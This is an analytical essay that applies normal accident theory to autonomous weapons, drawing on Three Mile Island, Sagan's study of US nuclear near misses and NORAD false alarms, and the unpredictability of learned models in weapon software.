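# Normal accident theory and autonomous weapons: complexity, tight coupling, human control and software that cannot be recovered

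## What normal accident theory says, and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organisations, explains why some technologies suffer serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) from cases in nuclear power, chemical production, aviation and shipping. Military analysts have since applied it to autonomous weapons, which use software to select and attack targets once a person has activated them. The question is whether designers can remove the possibility of a serious accident from such weapons. If they can't, more testing and better training will make accidents rarer without ending them, and governments will have to decide which of these weapons are worth having despite the remaining risk.

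### Component failures and system accidents

Normal accident theory starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings. Engineers know this and add alarms, buffers and backups. Most accidents that still happen are component failure accidents, in which something breaks and the damage spreads along a path that people understand and could have blocked. A system accident, or normal accident, needs at least two failures, each of which may be trivial. They interact in a way that no designer foresaw and no operator can understand at the time, and the interaction defeats the safeguards. These accidents are called "normal" because they come from the make-up of the system, not because they are frequent. Perrow regards them as rare and component failure accidents as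 vastly more common.

Two properties make a system prone to accidents of this kind. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It increases when components are close together, when feedback loops link subsystems, and when operators have to infer the machine's state from indirect signs. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has a good deal of interactive complexity. An assembly line has little, because a fault halfway along will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Perrow calls such systems linear.

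The other property is tight coupling. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe tightly coupled parts as so dependent on each other that a change in one rapidly affects the status of the others. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order and cannot be delayed for long, and the only substitutes available are those the designers provided beforehand. Loose coupling leaves people enough slack to absorb a failure or work around it.

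Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart and placed technologies on it. Four of the examples mark out its corners.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: people can understand a failure but may be unable to stop it spreading | Nuclear plant: failures combine unexpectedly and spread fast |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: faults are easy to follow, and there is time to deal with them | University: much happens that nobody planned, but a substitute can teach the class and a dean can reverse a decision |

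System accidents are a danger in the top right-hand corner of Perrow's chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow lists weapon systems among the technologies to which the theory applies, but the listing alone doesn't show that it does. A technology's position on the chart can also change. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine was, and air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. Perrow also came to think that the theory fits single, hard-wired systems better than the world at large. When scattered computers failed at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated.

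A system accident need not be a catastrophe, and Perrow's advice depends on whether it could be one. If a complex, tightly coupled system could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow recommends abandoning it, scaling it back sharply, or redesigning it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Even in such a system, an accident usually becomes a disaster only with bad luck. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential at American plants in 20 years. None coincided with the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly, such as a dense population nearby with no warning. It takes less bad luck for a weapon accident to become a disaster, because weapons are designed to find and destroy targets.

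### Three Mile Island

Perrow's standard example is the accident that prompted the theory, the partial meltdown of the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Plants of this type have two water circuits. The primary circuit carries heat from the reactor core to steam generators, where the secondary circuit takes up the heat and uses it to drive the turbine.

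At about four in the morning, the main pumps of the secondary circuit at Three Mile Island stopped. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, follows Perrow's book in tracing this to a leaking seal, which let moisture into an unrelated system that then shut the pumps off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* leaves open whether the fault was mechanical or electrical. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, so the water did not get through. A light on the control panel would have shown that the valve was closed, but a repair tag for other equipment was hanging over it.

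A reactor core goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Because the secondary circuit was no longer removing that heat, pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open while the control room instruments showed it closed. According to Scharre, all this took 13 seconds.

The accident went on for hours because the operators misunderstood the reactor's condition. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge, since it was always full in normal operation and nobody had seen a need for one. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the primary circuit, and assumed that if it held enough water, the core was covered too. But cooling water was escaping as steam through the stuck valve while the pressurizer seemed about to overfill,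 so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, they switched those off too. The water level fell and the core overheated.

The operators found the closed valve on the emergency line after eight minutes, but they took well over two hours to find the open relief valve. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of what the reactor's cooling system held, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account of the first day. If anyone had closed a backup valve or left the emergency pumps running, the owners would have faced only a minor inconvenience. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who had just arrived in the control room with the insight that saved the rest. The radiation that escaped did negligible harm. The NRC puts the average extra dose for the two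 million people in the area at about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Perrow counts four failures in this sequence. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The NRC, however, names personnel error alongside design deficiencies and component failures. Perrow's explanation is better for the crucial mistake, cutting back the water. The operators did what they had learned in training, and the designers had never considered that pockets of steam in the circuit could produce a misleading reading. His explanation fits the closed valve less well, because somebody left it closed and better maintenance would have prevented that.

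Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident in *Getting to Catastrophe* as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails regardless. Yet he also says that the people who ran Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard. The claim is that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. That may well be right, but it concerns a hypothetical accident. Critics have gone further and called the theory untestable.

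Later writers also use the term more loosely than Perrow did. Scharre includes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the 2011 Fukushima meltdown among the accidents that show why failure is inevitable in such systems. Perrow denied that Fukushima was a normal accident, because the company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and he said much the same of Challenger. The difference matters for weapons because an accident that follows from ignored warnings is a reason to manage the weapon better, and only an accident that careful management could not have prevented supports the stronger conclusion that some weapons should not exist.

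### Who decides in an emergency, and the high reliability reply

Perrow also found a difficulty in how organisations distribute authority. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is interactively complex, small failures can combine in unexpected ways, and only the operators beside the equipment are close enough to work out what is happening. They need the freedom to act on what they find. A system with both properties needs both kinds of authority at once, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible for one organisation to provide. Managers of risky systems tended to centralise too much. At Three Mile Island, for example, a standard response taught in advance made an unforeseen accident worse.

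The main rival view, high reliability theory, came from studying organisations that had not failed. *Organizing for Reliability* recounts that its founders began with a one-day workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson and set out to learn how organisations highly prone to failure had avoided it. In a passage reproduced in *High reliability organizations*, the political scientist Scott Sagan says they believed that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

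The theory sets several conditions for this. Leaders must give safety a high priority and make that plain to everyone. The organisation needs redundancy, with independent channels for communicating, deciding and acting that can cover for one another. Constant training and a strong shared culture must keep people alert. Those closest to a danger need the authority to respond to it, and everyone must learn from accidents and near misses.

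Shared culture is also the answer to Perrow's dilemma. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) explains that a high reliability organisation leaves decisions to people on the spot but centralises goals and habits of mind, so that operators acting alone still do what the centre would want. This is plausible for a crew that has trained together for years, but it is less clear how it would help with a problem that neither the crew nor the centre has imagined.

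A more damaging objection, from the safety engineers Dulac and colleagues, is that the organisations in the original studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The original researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when officers could delay or divert a flight if conditions looked bad. They also reported that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and where that is true there is little interactive complexity by Perrow's definition. The good safety records are real, but they come largely from organisations that lack the dangerous combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling.

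Dulac and colleagues also find the theory too pessimistic about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. They argue that Perrow treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Perrow himself recommends such redesigns, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They differ on how often a simpler design can still do the job.

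Williams reports an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that an accident may be inevitable only over a period much longer than anyone intends to operate the system, which would make its inevitability unimportant in practice. Scharre answers that exposure matters as much as time. Even a very unlikely failure becomes close to certain if enough units have enough chances to fail, and armed forces tend to buy weapons in quantity. Sagan tested normal accident theory against high reliability theory using the record of American nuclear forces.

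### Autonomous weapons and the position of the human

Scharre uses "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own once someone has activated it. People still write the criteria for a target, and a commander still decides to launch, but nobody chooses the particular radar or vehicle that the weapon will strike. Scharre is concerned about unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Scharre assumes throughout that the weapon works properly under most conditions, so the argument is about rare failures.

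Analysts sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding a target and attacking it:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack. The American HARM, a missile that homes in on radars, counts as a weapon of this kind even though nobody steers it after launch. It flies for only about four and a half minutes and can search very little, so the operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar.
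- **On the loop:** the weapon attacks without waiting for approval, and a person supervises and can stop it. The American Patriot air defence system works this way in its auto-fire mode, in which it engages any threat it detects once the crew has brought it to "ready".
- **Out of the loop:** nobody can supervise the weapon or step in while it operates. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can circle for more than two and a half hours over a wide area and dives into a radar when it finds one. Its operators need only a rough idea of where radars might be.

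The Patriot also has a mode in which the crew must approve every shot, so the human's role can depend on a machine's setting as well as its design. The labels do not guarantee much control by themselves. A person who approves shots needs enough information to refuse one, and a supervisor needs enough time to act. Scharre compares a supervisor without that time to someone in a self-driving car who is allowed to take the wheel in dense traffic at motorway speed, and calls this "the illusion of control".

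Autonomy in this sense is distinct from both of Perrow's properties, complexity and tight coupling. A land mine attacks with no human in the loop, yet its mechanism is about as simple as a weapon's can be. Scharre treats a machine's complexity as independent of the kind of control people have over it. Taking the human out of the loop mainly tightens coupling, because the delay while a person approves each attack gives the system slack. The weapon's complexity depends on its software and where it operates. Autonomy also settles Perrow's dilemma of authority in favour of central control. People far from the battlefield set the criteria beforehand, and no operator on the spot can depart from them when something unforeseen happens.

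## Sagan's test of the theory on American nuclear forces

By the early 1990s the United States had kept nuclear weapons for more than four decades, and none had gone off by accident. Many scholars and officials took this record as a sign that nuclear arsenals could keep deterring war safely. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to find out whether the record was as good as it looked, and whether high reliability theory or normal accident theory explained it better.

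### The design of the test

If high reliability theory is right, such archives should show backups catching errors and each mishap leading to a repair that prevents the next one. If normal accident theory is right, they should show safety devices interacting in ways nobody planned, one failure quickly causing others, and the same kinds of mistake recurring.

An investigator can look for these things without waiting for a nuclear explosion. An accident-free record cannot refute normal accident theory by itself, because a defender can say that the organisation has been lucky or that not enough time has passed. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, although they still think designers and operators should take it into account. Sagan's smaller predictions are a better test because they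 are easier to disprove.

American nuclear forces are a hard test of Perrow's theory. They had ample money, military discipline, constant training and layers of backup, and their leaders had strong reasons to prevent accidents. If good organisation can make a dangerous technology safe, it should have done so here. Evidence of system accidents in these forces therefore supports the theory more strongly than the same evidence from a badly run chemical plant would.

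Robertson's review, *The Limits of Safety*, lists the three cases on which Sagan tested the theories: the American response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the warning organisation at NORAD, and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Sagan also used later events, such as a nuclear alert in 1973, to see whether the armed forces had learned from earlier errors.

### Four incidents from the Cuban missile crisis

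The American armed forces grade their readiness for war on a scale called DEFCON, which runs from 5 in peacetime down to 1. During the crisis the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered DEFCON 3, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2. The higher alert made the forces harder to surprise, but it left many people handling nuclear weapons in a hurry and under unfamiliar conditions.

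Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at a military command centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the security fence. The guard also set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. According to a chronology from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Sagan's book where accounts differ, the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, and pilots there heard the klaxon to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. They knew there would be no practice alerts during DEFCON 3, so they believed that the Third World War had started. By the time a call to Duluth revealed the mistake, the aircraft were starting down the runway, and someone had to race out in a car and signal to them to stop.

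This incident is close to Perrow's model. The wiring fault did no harm until an unrelated event at another base exposed it, and a sensible rule against drills in a crisis took away the pilots' best reason to doubt the signal. Because interceptors are for shooting down aircraft, a crash or an attack on a friendly plane was a more realistic fear than an American nuclear strike on Cuba. Robertson exaggerates in writing that the bear nearly caused such a strike.

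No equipment failed at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. An Atlas intercontinental missile was ready there for a test flight scheduled before the crisis. Crews fitted nuclear warheads to the missiles around it but left its test payload in place. At four in the morning on 26 October, they launched it without further orders from Washington. According to Sagan's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), senior leaders were watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba at the time and did not know about the Atlas launch.

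Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk piece, adds that the Soviet Union fortunately had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation assumes that Soviet observers nevertheless knew about the change to nuclear warheads, but they could not have known that this launch was only a test. Two separately harmless plans had combined into something that might have looked like the start of an attack. Backups do little to prevent this kind of failure because everyone is carrying out an approved plan.

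At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, pressure to be ready led staff to knowingly give up a safeguard. Technicians were hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service without the usual handover procedures and safety checks. The base normally stored launch equipment and codes away from the missiles. On 26 October no armed guards were free to escort them from storage, so staff put them in the silo. A single operator could then have launched an armed missile. For the rest of the crisis, the base repeatedly put its missiles on alert and took them off again as technicians found and fixed defects.

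No unauthorised launch came close to happening. But the case is awkward for high reliability theory, which values the ability of people on the spot to adapt to unforeseen events. The staff at Malmstrom did adapt, but the way they solved the readiness problem created a safety problem.

The fourth incident took place at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, where operators watched for missiles from Cuba. On the afternoon of 26 October, a test missile launched from Florida worried the operators until they plotted its course. Orders then went out to tell radar stations about test launches in advance. Two days later, just before nine in the morning, the operators reported that a missile would hit a point 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. A test tape simulating a launch from Cuba had been running when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them.

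The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which cites Sagan's book for the incident, adds that other radars that should have covered the same area and contradicted the report were not operating. The facility that normally told the operators about passing satellites had also taken on other work because of the crisis. NORAD went on alert and learned that the alarm was false when 9.02 passed without an explosion.

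Moorestown is the best example of a system accident among the four. The tape, the satellite, the missing radars and the missing notice were all minor, and the staff could probably have coped with any one of them. The lesson learned two days earlier did not help, because it concerned test launches, not test tapes. That same afternoon, operators at a newly opened radar station in Laredo, Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD's staff thought the report came from Moorestown, so they gave it more weight than it deserved.

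### The false alarms at NORAD

By 1979, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command, depended on computers to watch for attacks on North America. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report from the auditors of the US Congress, counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in the system.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators investigating for the Senate Armed Services Committee, explain how the network operated in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detected the heat of a missile launch and ground radars then tracked the missile, so two kinds of physical evidence could confirm or contradict each other. NORAD analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon centre's backup. These posts also received some data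 directly from the sensors.

When a reading looked odd, duty officers at the command posts held a "missile display conference". If the commander of NORAD thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people. The last step was a "missile attack conference", which would include the President. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four times they went on to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater wrote that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

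Sagan examined the alarms that led to two of those four threat assessment conferences. At 8.50 a.m. on 9 November 1979, displays at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. Officers checked with a warning radar and the satellites, found no missiles, and ended the conference after six minutes.

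Press reports at the time blamed someone at NORAD for loading a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. NORAD was using its warning computers to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". This version supports Perrow better than the story of the wrong tape, because an unexplained connection between two functions of one machine is what he means by interactive complexity. But the remedy was straightforward. The Air Force built a separate $16 million test facility so that nobody would need to test software on the live system again, and GAO classed the failure as preventable.

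The best-known story about this alarm is probably wrong. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that the military assistant William Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report some 250 incoming missiles, called back to say there were 2,200, and called off the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone President Carter. But the alarm came at 8.50 in the morning, and Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether the call took place. Brzezinski may have confused two incidents. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents an earlier alarm, on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon called Odom at four in the morning about a missile off the coast of Oregon. A radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

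The other alarm began at 2.26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, several more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC had its bomber crews start their engines anyway, so that they could escape if the attack was real. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

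The cause was a failing 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of its outgoing messages.

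The duty officers concluded within minutes that the warnings were false, because the direct readings from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different figures. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference of that kind set off precautions of its own. As part of them, the airborne command post of American forces in the Pacific made a harmless flight, taking off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack.

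Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, the system sent out more false warnings, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Investigators disagreed about how serious the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to unleashing nuclear war. They found that "the total system worked properly", because people had judged the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, still uses their report to rebut the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. But GAO's auditors wrote in 1981 that false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

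These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because American forces could have worried the Soviet Union by sending up aircraft even if they were far from launching a missile. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own, an official would not rule this out.

### Why the armed forces learned less than they could have

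A conference abstract that shares the book's title, *Limits of safety*, summarises Sagan's explanation. Two of its three conditions, complexity and tight coupling, come from Perrow. In a complex organisation, extra safety devices often bring hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. Sagan gave more weight to the third condition, that people in an organisation have "parochial interests" that limit what it learns from accidents and near-accidents. For instance, a unit wants to avoid blame, and an armed service wants its weapons ready to fire. High reliability theory, by contrast, relies on everyone sharing the goal of safety and reporting the mistakes they see.

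Secrecy and missing records made learning harder. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that computer or communications faults produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these faults until June 1980. The public did not learn of another false alarm, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive published a declassified memorandum about it in 2012.

Sagan also found that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual. The chip did fail, but engineers had designed a test of the communications line that looked like an attack warning, and had given NORAD no way to see what NORAD was sending. Replacing the chip would not have fixed either of these design flaws.

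A Titan II missile accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 shows how blame can move down the ranks. Sagan discusses it in *On the Brink* (2013), his review in The American Scholar of a book about the accident. A repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, and fuel sprayed into the silo. The local commander wanted to open the silo hatch to let the vapour out. Officers at SAC headquarters overruled him because they feared that an explosion would then throw out the warhead. This is the conflict between local and central authority that Perrow described. Two mechanics went in to stop the leak, and when one of them, David Livingston, switched on a fan, a spark ignited the vapour. The explosion blew the missile through the closed hatch, and its nine-megaton warhead landed 200 yards from the silo without detonating. Livingston died. The Air Force said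 that nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, but the other mechanic strongly disputed this.

An incident of this sort is also easy to retell as a success, and if everyone agrees that the safeguards worked, nobody has much reason to ask why the organisation needed them so often. After Damascus, the secretary of the Air Force called the Titan "a perfectly safe system to operate". After the NORAD alarms, the defence secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step, though he warned that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was less comfortable and wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

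The armed forces did learn some things, however. After June 1980, NORAD changed its line-check message so that it no longer resembled a warning, added software to check outgoing messages, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor readings, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. This check loosened the coupling between a false message and a military reaction. The Damascus accident and others led to safer explosives and to devices that keep a warhead from detonating in a fire or a fall, but the engineers who developed them often had to overcome opposition from Air Force officials who feared they would reduce readiness.

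These repairs mostly dealt with the failure that had just happened. In October 1973, 11 years after the klaxon at Volk Field, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base during another DEFCON 3 alert. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer recalled them. In 1985, after the changes at NORAD, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that the system was still producing false events.

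Scholars disagree about whether this part of Sagan's explanation belongs to normal accident theory. Perrow welcomed it, writing in a 1994 symposium on the book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that adding interest groups and power replaces the theory rather than expanding it.

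Hopkins is right that people also hide mistakes in simple and loosely coupled organisations, and the cure may be independent investigators rather than giving up the technology. In Sagan's cases, complexity and coupling explain how the alarms at Moorestown and NORAD arose, while conflicting interests help to explain why similar weaknesses kept turning up.

### What a near miss is evidence of

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that the near misses Sagan describes, none of which became a disaster, could mean either that the United States was lucky or that its defences were robust enough to stop every error in time.

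Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, two of the Berkeley researchers behind high reliability theory, replied to Sagan in the same 1994 symposium. In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that Sagan had credited the group with a more confident theory than it held. Rochlin had found informal networks on aircraft carriers that supplemented the formal chain of command and became active only when an uncertain situation was developing fast.

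People also caught errors in several of Sagan's incidents. The driver at Volk Field improvised, and SAC's staff telephoned NORAD instead of relying on the screen. On this view, the people in the system are one of its safeguards, and the errors they caught should count as successes. But improvisation also produced the arrangement at Malmstrom.

Calculations of the combined risk from nuclear incidents rest on assumed odds, because nobody knows the actual risk in any of them. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation supposes that each of 20 incidents had a one in a hundred chance of ending in disaster. The chance of surviving all 20 would then be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, roughly the same as surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If the risk were one in ten, the chance of surviving just seven incidents would be less than half.

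The clean record also limits how risky each incident could plausibly have been. If every incident carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 incidents, this chance drops below 5 percent only if *p* is more than about 14 percent, so the record is compatible with quite dangerous incidents. If one instead counts all 147 conferences about possible threats in 1979 and 1980, the same reasoning makes any risk above about 2 percent unlikely. The result depends on what one counts as a near miss, which is the point in dispute. Sagan was also looking for close calls, and the archives hold no matching list of small errors that went no further.

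Asking what ended each incident is more useful. In June 1980, the officers used a check that engineers had built into the system, a separate route for sensor data, and it worked as intended. That alarm is good evidence for the safeguards, as Hart and Goldwater thought. At Volk Field, the correct information arrived so late that only someone in a fast car could stop the aircraft. At Moorestown, the radars that should have shown whether the warning was real were not running. At Vandenberg, nobody on the American side intervened, and the outcome depended on what Soviet forces could see and how they understood it. At Malmstrom, a safeguard was missing, and no missile was launched without authority because the operators never tried to launch one.

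The Union of Concerned Scientists takes a sensible middle position. It says that in most incidents only one or two things went wrong, and many posed no serious risk in themselves, but failures are so frequent that some safeguards are often already out of action when the next problem occurs. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. The sixth worked, which was enough that day but hardly shows that the bomb was safe.

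Sagan similarly answers the optimists that the same false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officials might have launched the bombers. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the book's conclusion that political leaders demanded weapons that were always ready to fire at a moment's notice but never had a serious accident or were used without authorisation. Sagan considered this impossible to guarantee. He concluded that the armed forces had managed it with "less success than we knew" but "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

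The second half of that verdict is a concession, because the organisations did better than normal accident theory would suggest. The test supports a moderate version of the theory. System accidents begin even in a disciplined, well-funded organisation. Such an organisation does not reliably learn to prevent them, but it may stop nearly all of them before they do great harm. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments between the schools have hardly changed.

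The record is also less reassuring if the conditions that saved people no longer hold. In most of these incidents, someone with a few minutes to spare noticed that something did not fit. An autonomous weapon attacks without that human check. Even in the nuclear forces, people were getting less time for doubt. By 1979 the American war plan had an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. In a memorandum that autumn, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued against launching on electronic warning because he did not trust the warning systems to show reliably whether American missiles were under attack. In 1962 NORAD could confirm that the Moorestown alarm was false by waiting until the predicted impact time, 9.02, had passed. Commanders who plan to launch before the first warhead lands cannot wait that long.

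## Whether AI-enabled weapons are too complex and opaque to predict

Nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual attacks, so people must exercise most of their control over it before launch. According to Scharre, to control an autonomous system, operators must be able to predict how it will behave where they use it, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does something they did not intend. If they cannot reach the weapon after launch, they can rely only on prediction. Perrow's first condition, interactive complexity, therefore matters a great deal for such weapons.

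### Four sources of surprise

Coding errors are the most familiar source of surprise. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, a figure from a 2004 programming handbook. At that rate, a program of a million lines would contain at least 15,000 errors. Most never matter, and a programmer who finds one can usually understand and fix it. In Perrow's terms, an accident caused by a single error alone is a component failure.

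Software can also surprise people when every component works as designed. Suppose one rule switches off a drone's radio near the enemy so that nobody can locate it, and another makes the drone carry on with its last orders when it hears nothing from base. Each rule is sensible, but together they may cause the drone to carry out an attack that its commanders have called off. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) that Maas credits to John Borrie, points to real accidents of this kind in aviation, in which autopilots were working correctly. In some of them, the pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing.

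Other surprises come from the environment. In February 2007, a group of American F-22 fighters was flying from Hawaii to Japan when their computers failed at the international date line, and the pilots lost navigation and other systems. They followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii, and engineers corrected the software within days. The cause was a coding error, so the categories overlap, but the error did no harm until the aircraft crossed the date line, and test pilots could have flown over the continental United States for years without finding it.

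An autonomous weapon's environment also includes whoever happens to be there. UNIDIR describes a hypothetical weapon that is allowed to attack any unidentified moving vehicle in an area. If an ambulance or a bus full of civilians drives in, the assumption that made the software acceptable is no longer true, even though the software has not changed.

The fourth source is the learned model. Engineers show a statistical model many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal values until its answers are useful, so nobody writes down the rule that tells a tank from a lorry. UNIDIR repeats a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that was supposed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. If all the tank photographs come from cloudy days, the weather is as good a clue as the tank, and the network will pass every test that uses pictures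 from the same collection. The engineers who repaired the F-22 could look for faulty code, but here the code is correct and the mistake is spread across the network's learned values.

### Maas's argument and the difference between opacity and complexity

Maas argues that AI systems meet all the conditions for normal accidents. They are complex and opaque, they often act too fast for a supervisor to stop them, and the people who run them have goals besides safety. Maas concludes that many applications may be "even more susceptible to normal accidents" than nuclear power or aviation.

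Maas points out that for some AI systems nobody knows what a near miss would look like. Sagan could find near misses in the archives because a false alarm is hard to overlook when bomber crews start their engines, but a weapon that picks the right vehicle for the wrong reason would be recorded as a success. UNIDIR adds that a failing system may keep working but behave very differently. The first visible sign of a fault could therefore be an unintended engagement.

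This problem is serious, but engineers can reduce it by storing what the weapon's sensors recorded and rerunning the software on slightly different images to see how close it came to another choice. Nobody can rerun a reactor accident this way. However, the method only works if engineers can recover the weapon or its data, and many munitions destroy themselves when they strike.

Maas allows for two exceptions. AI systems are less prone to normal accidents when people have time to review a decision before anything irreversible happens, as with advice to a court on sentencing. The risk is also lower when everybody involved wants the system to be safe and will share what they learn, as in health care or transport. Maas thinks neither exception holds on the battlefield. That is a little too sweeping, since an army has a strong reason to stop its weapons from killing its own soldiers, although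 it is very unlikely to tell an enemy about the faults it finds.

Both Maas and UNIDIR tend to conflate opacity with Perrow's two properties. For example, UNIDIR says that machine learning systems tend to be tightly coupled because many of them consist of a single network that is largely opaque after training. That is a reason to call them opaque, but it doesn't show that there is little time or slack to deal with a failure, which is what tight coupling means.

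Opacity in one component does not make a whole system interactively complex. A munition might fly for five minutes over a fixed patch of sea, using a learned image recogniser that can output only yes or no. Nobody may be able to explain why the recogniser gives a particular output, but it can go wrong in only two ways, by accepting a false target or rejecting a real one, and the designers can plan for both. The operators don't know when an error will happen, but they know what kind of error to expect and roughly where its effects will end.

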